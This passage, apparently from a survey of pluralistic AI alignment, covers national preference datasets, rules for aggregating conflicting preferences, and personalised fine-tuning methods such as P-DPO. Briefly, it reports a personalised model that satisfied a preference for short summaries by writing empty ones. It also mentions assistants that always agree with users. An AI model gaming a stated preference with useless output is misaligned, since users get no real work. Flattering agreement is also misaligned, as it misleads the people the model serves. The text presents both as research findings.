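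Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss to the training method. When they used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers instead of DPO, the models kept 23 per cent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. PLURAL therefore contains more national difference than DPO captured. But most of the variation was still missing, and a wider spread does not guarantee that each model moved towards the right country.

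### Asking people what is typical

The automated test used a model as the judge, so the researchers also recruited 176 people through Prolific. Of these, 104 compared the PLURAL-trained model with the original Llama, and 72 compared it with the model trained on Community Alignment. Each person read ten dilemmas, each with two answers, and chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The researchers left out Malaysia and Zimbabwe, which had too few people on the panel.

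| PLURAL-trained model chosen over | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% (not significant) | | 57% (not significant) |

The results for India and Japan are encouraging. Brazil's 58 per cent may reflect a small real advantage that 40 people were too few to confirm, but 52 per cent is close to chance. Overall, the study did not establish that people find PLURAL's answers more typical than Community Alignment's.

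The percentages would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts out of 900 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, to make the contrast visible. The evaluators were also far from representative of their countries. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. This is partly why Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators about their country. A young man can report what is common in India without sharing it, though his report may still reflect the people he knows.

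Some evaluators may have responded to details that aren't values. For a family reunion, the PLURAL-trained model suggested setting up a WhatsApp group, which one evaluator called "quintessentially Indian".

A person may also not want the typical answer. One Japanese evaluator wrote that their society stresses harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The survey asked which answer better matched people's own values, but Agarwal and colleagues left those replies out of their analysis because the sample was too small to estimate a whole population's values. The replies could still have shown how often the answer people prefer differs from the typical one, which matters for an assistant that talks to one person at a time.

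### When a country's view is that women should come second

The survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. If a respondent strongly agrees, PLURAL contains triplets whose preferred answer argues for that position. The same is true for respondents who think bribery is justifiable. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to impose their own values on the data and left others to decide what to do with such views.

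The adapted models came no closer on average to their countries' scores for gender egalitarianism. The researchers suggest that Llama's earlier safety training counteracted the adaptation, because a closer match with some countries would require less egalitarian answers. That is plausible but untested. Using the same triplets to train a version of Llama that had no safety training would help to settle whether this explanation is right. The average could also hide gains in one country and losses in another.

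A serious argument for keeping these answers is that a developer who removes them decides which of a country's values count. Pluralistic alignment began as an objection to a few people in rich countries making such decisions for everyone. A model trained on only the agreeable parts of a culture also misrepresents it.

The argument is strongest when someone wants to know what people in a country think. A model can report that 60 per cent of them would give men priority for jobs without recommending it. The argument is harder to apply to advice. Suppose a woman in that country asks whether to apply for a post that her unemployed male cousin also wants. A model that followed the majority would tell her not to apply, though she may belong to the other 40 per cent and would lose her chance at the job. If the model refused to give that advice, the people who hold the majority view would lose only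 influence over her decision.

This suggests a possible rule that models should adapt to people's values about their own lives, but not to their views about what others should be allowed to have. A model following it could help a user who puts family first take in her mother, but would decline to tell women to give up jobs for men. The rule is harder to apply in practice because in many families the duty to care for a parent falls on a daughter, who may have to leave work to do it. A value that sounds neutral can therefore have the same result as one that explicitly names women.

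PLURAL records each respondent's sex, so developers can check whether women and men in a country agree. It has about 50 women per country, which gives a percentage for women a margin of error of up to 14 points. A sample that size can reveal a deep split between women and men but not a moderate one. The full survey has at least 1,000 respondents in nearly every country and would give a much clearer answer.

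## Combining preferences that conflict

A developer who trains one model for everybody has to decide, deliberately or by default, what happens when groups of users want different answers. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, while the other 30 per cent prefer A only one time in ten. Across all users, the share of choices that go to A is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$$

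The reward gap that best fits this figure is $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66, which describes neither group. The majority's choices imply a gap of 2.2 in favour of A, and the minority's imply a gap of 2.2 in favour of B. A reward model trained on the pooled data scores A as moderately better for everyone.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that this happens with any number of groups. Given enough data, a single reward model predicts the average

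$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(A \succ B \mid x)$$

where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the data and $p_u$ is the probability that its members prefer A. The smaller and more distinctive a group is, the worse the average fits it. In a test with users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally common groups with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one in the training data, accuracy was 72 per cent for the larger group and 42 per cent for the smaller, which is worse than tossing a coin.

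### From the average user to the worst-off group

To compare the alternatives, let $p$ be the proportion of the time that the model gives answer A, and let a group's satisfaction be how often its members prefer the answer they get to the other one:

$$S_{\text{majority}} = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p), \qquad S_{\text{minority}} = 0.1p + 0.9(1-p)$$

Always giving A satisfies the majority 90 per cent of the time and the minority 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF comes close to always giving A. If the model gave both answers equally often before RLHF and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution gives A more than 99 per cent of the time.

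The simplest alternative is to give the minority more weight, but this doesn't produce a compromise if the developer still maximises a weighted average. The best policy switches from always choosing A, which the majority prefers, to always choosing B, which the minority prefers, as soon as the minority's weight passes one half.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula from welfare economics that does allow compromises. Applied to the two groups' satisfaction, and without a constant that they add to each term, it is

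$$J = \sum_u w_u\, h_\rho(S_u), \qquad h_\rho(S) = \begin{cases} S^\rho/\rho & \rho \neq 0 \\ \log S & \rho = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $w_u$ is the group's weight. At $\rho = 1$ this is the weighted average. Lower values of $\rho$ make a gain count for more when the group receiving it is badly served. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off group matters, and the objective becomes the max-min rule:

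$$\max_p \min_u S_u(p)$$

With the groups' sizes as weights, the formula gives these results for the example:

| Rule | Model gives A | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average ($\rho = 1$) | 100% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Logarithm ($\rho = 0$) | 75% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| $\rho = -1$ | 63% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The max-min rule lowers average satisfaction by 16 points. It also ignores how large the groups are, so a minority of 1 per cent would still get its preferred answer half the time. Ding and colleagues prove that, in their own problem, the weights similarly become irrelevant when $\rho$ is low enough. *MPO* (2025) links max-min training to training on a weighted sum of rewards. Max-min amounts to using the weights least favourable to the model, which in the example are equal for the two groups.

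Under the max-min rule, every user has an equal chance of getting an answer that suits them or one that probably doesn't. A model given each user's group could satisfy both groups 90 per cent of the time, which is much of the appeal of user-specific models. A developer limited to one model might do better by looking for a third answer that both groups accept.

### Training for the worst-off group

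Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. If the groups aren't recorded, they infer them by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retraining each reward model on its assigned users, and repeating until the assignments stop changing. Then they train the language model, adjusting it at each step to raise the reward of the group whose average reward is lowest.

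The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The method sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but the test was easy because GPT-4 simulated the users by following written preferences. Real people seldom fall into such clear groups, and demographic labels explain little of how their preferences differ.

For one pair of groups, the max-min model beat the original Tulu 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. An ordinary model trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second scored 55 and 45 per cent. The researchers seem to have trained the max-min model on equal numbers from each group, and an ordinary model with the same balance scored 56 and 52 per cent. About half of the second group's 15-point gain could therefore have come from balancing the data. With only 50 test prompts,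 each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. Suppose a developer adds ten points to every reward in one group's model. The model still predicts that group's choices equally well, because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, but max-min training would now neglect the group because it appears well served. Developers need a common zero and a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. The percentages in the table avoid this problem, but a slight preference counts as much in them as a desperate one.

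### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a hypothetical assistant for American college applicants to show the problem with ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences. Most of the assistant's users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which supports students from poorer families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one point of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 points, but in four out of five comparisons users would choose the answer that leaves it out.

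Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings can reveal it if people use the scale in the same way. PRISM's participants gave ratings on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the slider hid the underlying score so that people would not anchor on numbers. Even so, one person's scores may not be comparable with another's. Giving strong feelings full weight could also let a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else.

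The researchers' own proposal is to estimate a whole distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $m_y$ and a standard deviation $s_y$ for each answer $y$. When someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}$$

A large $s_y$ marks an answer that people judge very differently. To measure how much of the variation the answers themselves account for, the researchers compute

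$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_y)}{\mathrm{Var}(m_y) + \mathbb{E}(s_y^2)}$$

The $r^2$ statistic is the share of variation in preference scores that the responses themselves explain. The rest comes from information the reward model is not given, such as who was judging. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two combined without labels showing which instruction each annotator had followed.

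A developer can then be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its distribution, so that an answer some people find terrible gets a low score. The researchers tried this on prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. With cautious scoring, the best version that estimated the spread did so 13 per cent of the time. Without cautious scoring, the same version did so 32 per cent of the time, so estimating the spread did not help on its own. Cautious scoring gave this version 66 per cent accuracy in judging helpfulness, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

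This method needs no group labels, so it can be used on old datasets. Without them, however, it cannot show who objects to an answer, or whether a wide spread reflects two opposed groups or many undecided people. The experiment also tested a conflict between two sets of instructions, and conflicts between social groups may be harder to detect.

### Treating comparisons as votes

Economists and political scientists have studied rules for combining conflicting preferences for centuries, in a field called social choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how these rules apply to language models. One of their main points is that ordinary preference training already follows a voting rule. If a reward model can give every answer any score and has unlimited data, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person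 prefers the answer to a random alternative:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

This favours the answer the majority prefers when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose a model can suggest that the user's mother move to a care home, have a visiting carer, or move in with the user. 55 per cent of users rank the care home first, then the carer, then moving in, while the other 45 per cent rank the carer first, then moving in, then the care home.

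| Answer | Against care home | Against carer | Against moving in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Carer | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Moving in | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The carer has the highest Borda score, although most users would choose the care home. Borda scoring favours widely acceptable options, and nobody ranks the carer last. Critics object that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones. But counting only first choices can also mislead, since even the most popular model in PRISM's American sample was people's top choice only 45 per cent of the time.

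Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts how many contests each answer wins. The care home wins both of its contests and comes first. In the earlier example with answers A and B, a majority vote would turn the 66 per cent into 100 per cent and remove the minority's preferences from the data.

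The Borda result also depends on which candidate responses people see. If the model never suggested moving in, the care home would beat the carer by 55 to 45. An answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which one wins. Near-copies cause a related problem, because generating five versions of one suggestion changes what every other answer is compared with. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

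Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone who favours the care home claimed to like the carer least, the carer's score would fall to 45 per cent and the care home would win.

Maximal lotteries use a different approach and may choose answers at random. Let $M(y,y')$ be the percentage of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the percentage who prefer $y'$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p^*$ such that

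$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*,\, y' \sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

where $q$ is any other way of choosing answers. No alternative can beat the lottery on average. It is useful when majorities go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because it then divides the probability among all three. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same goal by having it compete against versions of itself.

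Despite their name, maximal lotteries don't protect minorities. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always chooses it, so in the two-group example it always gives A. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose a version that guards against this. They compute a separate matrix $M^{(k)}$ for each group and choose

$$\max_p \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \min_q \; p^\top \Big(\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}\Big) q$$

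where $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of the population and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of population mixes that the developer wants to guard against. If that set includes every possible mix, the rule chooses A and B equally often, as max-min did.

The researchers tested the rule on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn groups disagreed about which model was better 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its choices among four models. On votes that the researchers had held back, the robust lottery raised the win rate of the worst-served groups and modestly lowered that of the best-served. The only group information in LMArena's public data is the language of people's prompts, so the researchers could not check other kinds of group there.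 They used ethnic groups in a second dataset, HUMAINE, and found similar results.

### What the datasets can support

| Rule | Data it needs | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights | Respondents' groups, with enough people in each | Yes, for larger groups | Yes, in five countries |
| Max-min | Groups, and satisfaction on a common scale | Groups, and ratings that people may use differently | Groups, but only choices |
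| Reward distribution | Many comparisons, and several judges per prompt to check the results | Few answers with several judges | Ten or more judges for 2,582 prompts |
| Voting rules | The same answers compared by several people | Enough to rank 21 models, seldom enough for single answers | Yes, for the same 2,582 prompts |

Strength of preference is the hardest information to supply. If choices split evenly between two answers, people may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. One comparison per person is not enough to distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions, because a person with a strong preference chooses more consistently. This works only if the dataset shows which comparisons came from the same person, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. Halpern and colleagues also cite a result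 that choosing the best of three answers reveals far more than choosing between two. Community Alignment's choices among four should be informative for the same reason, but developers lose some of that information if they split each choice into separate pairs.

*MixDPO*, the variant of DPO that accounts for the strength of preferences, breaks down its PRISM results by type of conversation, age, gender, education and employment. This breakdown can show whether results are poor for a group, but the method does not specify how much one group's loss should count against another's gain. The tests of max-min training and robust lotteries used data other than PRISM.

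Ding and colleagues used simulated data to study whom developers should ask when they can't ask everyone. They assume that a model predicts most of the choices and humans supply the rest. Their method picks the comparisons where a human label would most increase the welfare formula, with $S_u$ replaced by how accurately the labels represent each person. When the method used true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons and gave priority to a chosen group and to badly represented people, it closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. The people in this training experiment were invented characters with synthetic preferences, so the result does not show how well the method would work with real respondents.

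*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several rules for combining groups' rewards. On a ranking task, rewards based on Borda scores gave the best results, with an average alignment score of 0.61. A model trained on population averages scored 0.38, but it used supervised fine-tuning, so the training method may explain part of the difference.

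### Should preferences be the target?

All these rules assume that a model ought to follow people's preferences in the first place. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A good assistant serves the people who use it.
2. People usually know better than a developer what serves them.
3. Their choices between answers show what they want.
4. No user's preferences matter more than another's.

If all four are true, developers should train models on a fair combination of users' choices. This argument explains what was wrong with letting a few dozen contractors choose for everyone. Following it would also limit a developer's power to impose its own tastes.

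The second premise fails when people are short-sighted or ill-informed. Someone who shows a model a bad business plan may prefer praise to criticism and lose their savings. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may choose an answer that leaves it out. Defenders can reply that the preferences that count are the ones people would have if they were informed and had time to think. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so somebody has to guess them, which returns power to the developer. Asking people again weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out, would help for some questions.

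The third premise is also doubtful when a choice is arbitrary or reflects only the writing style. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that preferences cannot capture everything people value. They propose that models should follow standards suited to their role, as a good doctor does instead of simply giving patients whatever they ask for. They say everyone with a stake should help negotiate these standards.

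A more serious problem is that people have preferences about how others should live. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and argued that counting them means counting some people twice, once in their own lives and again in other people's. The conflict over gender equality in PLURAL is an example. External preferences are hard to separate out in preference datasets because respondents often judge advice meant for somebody else. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their ratings are more likely to reflect what they wanted for themselves. A model wrote many of Community Alignment's prompts, and an annotator who prefers a traditional reply to one of them may want it personally or may think others should hear it.

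### Who sets the limits

A common reply is to let models adapt to people's preferences within limits. The developer first excludes some answers, such as those that would harm other people, then applies one of the rules above to the rest. Halpern and colleagues mention calls for similar limits on adapting a model to each user, because an assistant that always agrees with people may narrow what they read and harden their views.

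Limits are essential for max-min training in particular. If 1 per cent of users want a model to encourage violence, a max-min model does so half the time in the two-answer example. But limits can also override any rule, so the choice of limits may matter more than the choice of rule on the most contested questions. If the developer forbids answer B, the model always gives A, whether the developer uses max-min, Borda or a lottery.

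Developers currently set the limits mostly by themselves. They can act quickly and are responsible for what they release, but they are a small group in a few rich countries, which is the problem broader preference data were supposed to solve. If each country's majority set the limits instead, it would decide which minorities deserve protection.

Another option is to ask the public for principles. In a 2024 study by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the views of about 1,000 Americans. This widened the group of people who shaped the principles, but only within one country. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a list of principles is itself the product of combining people's preferences, and somebody must still decide what to do when principles conflict. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that the principles should come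 from a fair process and be justifiable to the people a model affects. People who disagree about values may also disagree about which process is fair, although they can sometimes accept a decision they dislike if they had a say in it.

Public consultation is therefore a better basis for limits than a developer's judgement alone, but someone still has to make the final decision. Xu and colleagues suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting judges' reasons. A developer could likewise publish each limit with the objections to it and the groups that raised them. Those groups could then use this record when the developer next revises the limits.

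## Fine-tuning for everyone, for a group or for one person

Rules for combining conflicting preferences assume that everyone will use the same model. If a model can answer different users differently, a developer can avoid some of the conflicts. For example, one user can get advice on adapting a house for her mother, and another can get a list of care homes. But the model then needs a way to tell the two users apart.

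| Approach | What training changes | Data it needs | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the user in the prompt | Nothing | A profile, or a summary of past conversations | Tailored answers as soon as a description exists |
| Pooled fine-tuning | One model | Comparisons, with or without names attached | The same model as everyone else |
| Group fine-tuning | A model or adapter for each group, or one model that reads a group label | Comparisons labelled by group, with enough in each | The model for whichever group the developer assigns them to |
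| Personalised fine-tuning | One model, plus a few numbers for each user | Several comparisons from each person, linked by an identifier | A generic version, until they have judged some answers |

Describing the user in the prompt requires no extra training, but the model has to infer what, say, a 60-year-old retired woman would want to read. It also has to process the description again in every conversation.

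Pooled fine-tuning trains one model on everyone's preferences without telling it whose they are. *PRISM-X* points out that such a model can still adapt a little, because questions carry clues about the people who ask them. If religious people ask most of the questions about prayer, the model learns how to answer such questions mainly from their choices.

### Models for groups

A developer could train a full copy of the model for each group, but training adapters takes less compute. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained adapters with DPO on feedback split by demographic group, using seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It used the same number of ratings from each group so that differences in the amount of data would not distort the comparison.

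Another option is to train one model that reads a group label. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used data from 187 Reddit forums and put the forum's name before each question. They treated a comment as the forum's preferred answer over an earlier one if it had at least twice as many upvotes. Adding the forum's name raised a reward model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for science forums and 1.2 for forums on gender and sexuality, from starting levels between 63 and 66 per cent. Language models trained with the names gave worse answers when given the wrong name, so they did use the names. Kumar and colleagues suggest that where the name didn't help, the question had already made it redundant.

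Countries give similarly small gains. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They began with a "global" reward model trained on other people's preferences and used it to sort each country's comparisons. Their method discards most of the comparisons that the global model already predicts well. It then gives each remaining comparison the weight

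$$W = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{glo}}(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{glo}}(y_r \succ y_c \mid x)},\, 1\right)^{1/b}$$

where $p_{\text{glo}}$ is the probability the global model assigns to a choice, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $b$ sets how sharply the weights fall. With $b = 1$, a Chilean choice to which the global model gave a 20 per cent chance counts for a quarter of a comparison, and one to which it gave 5 per cent counts for about a twentieth. The researchers wanted the model to learn from mild differences and not from errors or extreme views. But the rule can't tell an error from a strong and genuine cultural difference, so it plays down both.

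This is how often the reward models predicted people's choices, averaged over the seven countries:

| Training | OpenAssistant (small) | Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the global model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only those the global model got wrong | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

In the third row, the smaller model's result is 15 points lower than with ordinary training and worse than chance, though Oh and colleagues call it "slightly worse". A model trained only on a country's departures from the global pattern learns to treat those departures as the norm. Tülu 3's 39 per cent is close to the 37 per cent it would get by reversing all its original predictions.

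The gains in the other rows are too small to conclude much from, since the researchers tested on 15 per cent of each country's participants, roughly 7 to 14 people. Their main comparisons also leave out a model trained on another country's participants, so some of the small model's improvement may come from adapting to PRISM's conversations in general. The same doubt applies to PLURAL's country models, since most of their improvement seems to have been common to all five.

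On GlobalOpinionQA, the new method raised the small model's average similarity to national survey answers from 83.0 to 89.7 per cent, though the score for Australia fell slightly. The average covers only four countries. It excludes New Zealand and Israel, where the researchers judged that ordinary training had done better on PRISM.

Group data are more useful when the questions are about shared knowledge. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including social customs, proverbs and things that locals take for granted. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers used DPO to train models on the best and worst answer to each question. On separate test questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for Chinese culture, from 3.3 to 3.9 for Arab and from 2.6 to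 3.1 for Japanese. Mistral 7B barely improved on the Chinese questions.

Only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. That may be enough for questions about customs, such as which gift would offend a Chinese host. When Guo and colleagues had other native speakers rate a sample again, the two sets of ratings agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement). But two people can't represent Chinese opinion on whether a daughter should give up her job to look after her mother. Adding questions about foreign cultures to the training data also improved the models' scores on the local culture, so a group's own data alone are not always the best training even for that group.

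All these methods treat the members of a group alike. Oh and colleagues warn that a national model can hide the views of minorities within the country. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) makes the same criticism of Modular Pluralism, which attaches a separately trained module for each community but does not model variation within a community.

### Personalised DPO

Personalised fine-tuning uses a person's own choices. A separate model for each user would need far more comparisons than anyone will supply, so researchers train one model together with a "user embedding" for each person, a small set of numbers that represents their tastes. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this method called personalised DPO, or P-DPO, which the PRISM-X researchers later tested on people.

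A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO puts ten extra lists in front of the user's prompt. They work like ten additional words, except that training sets their values directly and they need not correspond to any real word. In the version used for PRISM-X, they are a weighted mix of components that all users share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, V_k$$

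Here $e_u$ is the embedding for user $u$, $V_k$ is one of $K$ shared components, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much of that component the user's embedding contains. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a separate embedding ten tokens long would take 40,960 numbers per user, or about 61 million for PRISM's 1,500 participants. With ten shared components, one of the settings Li and colleagues tried, the components take about 410,000 numbers and each user adds only ten. Training fits the components to all users' comparisons and each user's ten weights to that user's own comparisons.

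Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together. For each comparison, let

$$\Delta(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

This is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, except that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, now also sees the embedding of user $u$. The frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, does not. The P-DPO loss is

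$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r,u)}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(\Delta(u_0)\big)\Big]$$

where $u_0$ is a generic user and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term trains the model to reproduce a choice when it knows who made it. The second uses the same choice but hides the name, so the generic embedding learns from everybody.

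Suppose people choose response A over response B 70 per cent of the time. The second term moves the generic version towards a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of A, just as ordinary DPO would. The first term lets someone who keeps choosing answers like B have a version that favours B. Setting $\alpha = 0$ trains only the generic version, while $\alpha = 1$ leaves the model with nothing suitable for new users. A new user gets the generic embedding, along with any written profile they have supplied.

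Li and colleagues first tested the method on ten annotators of summaries, replacing their real preferences with invented ones. In the invented data, seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. The researchers count this as a success because an empty summary is the shortest possible. The result also shows that personalised training can satisfy a preference with a useless answer.

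A further test used six invented users with sharply opposed tastes. Some preferred friendly answers, for example, and others unfriendly ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the personalised model beat an ordinary DPO model about 91 per cent of the time.

On PRISM, which records real people's preferences, the win rate fell to between 62 and 66 per cent. GPT-4o judged the responses by playing each person. The win rate overstates the model's advantage, because ties counted as wins for both sides, which put the break-even point above 50 per cent. Half of the 20 users in the test were also new to the model, which had no individual embedding for them, so any gain with those users came from something other than knowing their tastes.

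### Reward factorisation

The same idea works for reward models. Reward factorisation assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that everyone shares:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

where $\phi_j(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on base reward $j$ and $w_{u,j}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. Imagine two base rewards, one for practical help and one for attention to family duty. The care-home answer scores 3 and 1 on them, and the answer about taking in the user's mother scores 1 and 3. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the first answer a reward of 1.4 and the second 2.6, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose the second 77 per cent of the time. Someone with the opposite weights will choose the first equally often.

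Real base rewards have no names like "warmth" or "piety". Training finds the weights and the base rewards together, and many different combinations give exactly the same predictions. A developer therefore can't assume that any one base reward stands for a recognizable trait, which makes it difficult to tell users what the system has inferred about them.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the base rewards from one set of users and then keep them fixed. For a new user, they fit only the weights:

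$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)} -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\big[\phi_j(x,y_c) - \phi_j(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The sum runs over the new user's own comparisons, and the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers learned the base rewards from half of 1,286 PRISM participants and treated the other half as newcomers, with fewer than four comparisons from each person on average. For newcomers, a single shared reward model predicted 61 per cent of choices and LoRe predicted 71 per cent. PAL, a rival method, reached 71 per cent for people in its training data but 59 per cent for newcomers, so little of what it learned carried over to other people.

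Ten points is a surprisingly large gain from fewer than four comparisons. In the same paper, newcomers who annotated Reddit summaries gave 50 comparisons each, but LoRe beat the shared model by only about two to six points. PRISM's participants may have more varied tastes, which could explain the larger gain, but another team needs to replicate the PRISM result.

A system can also choose which questions to ask a user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each new comparison as the one whose outcome they can least predict from their current estimate of the user's weights. If the user has so far compared only secular answers, the method should soon offer a contrast that involves religion. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. They then steer the model's answers towards the user's reward without changing the model's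 weights, and people preferred the results to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. Some of that advantage could come from changes that almost any user would like.

Bose and colleagues point out that most studies only predict people's choices because a dataset contains judgements of old answers, and researchers can't usually go back to ask the same people about new ones. The PRISM-X team did go back and ask them.

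### The same people, two years later

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants returned for a new experiment, which the team published in May 2026. They came from 52 countries, presumably counted by birth, since PRISM's participants had lived in only 38. The researchers had used the 2023 ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, with ordinary DPO on everyone's preferences and with P-DPO. Each participant compared these two models with the original Llama and with a Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

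The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of description-based model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description contained either demographic details such as age, gender and employment, or those details plus a summary GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier ratings and statements.

Participants did not know which model was which. They held conversations in PRISM's three original domains (open, values and controversy) and a new one, their emotional wellbeing. In each domain, they wrote one opening message, saw all four models' answers and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

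| | Personalised | Pooled | Original Llama | Description in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to the original | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to the original | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to the original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the original, including on the new subject of wellbeing. Pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings, and the remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant. The differences between the two fine-tuned models in first choices and prices just missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and the difference in rankings was not close to significant.

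Even those 1.5 points may not all come from knowing the individual. The two models also had different training objectives, and only one had ten extra lists of numbers. None of the four models used another person's embedding as a control, like the wrong community names in *ComPO*. If people had liked responses made with a stranger's embedding just as much, the benefit would not have come from knowing the individual.

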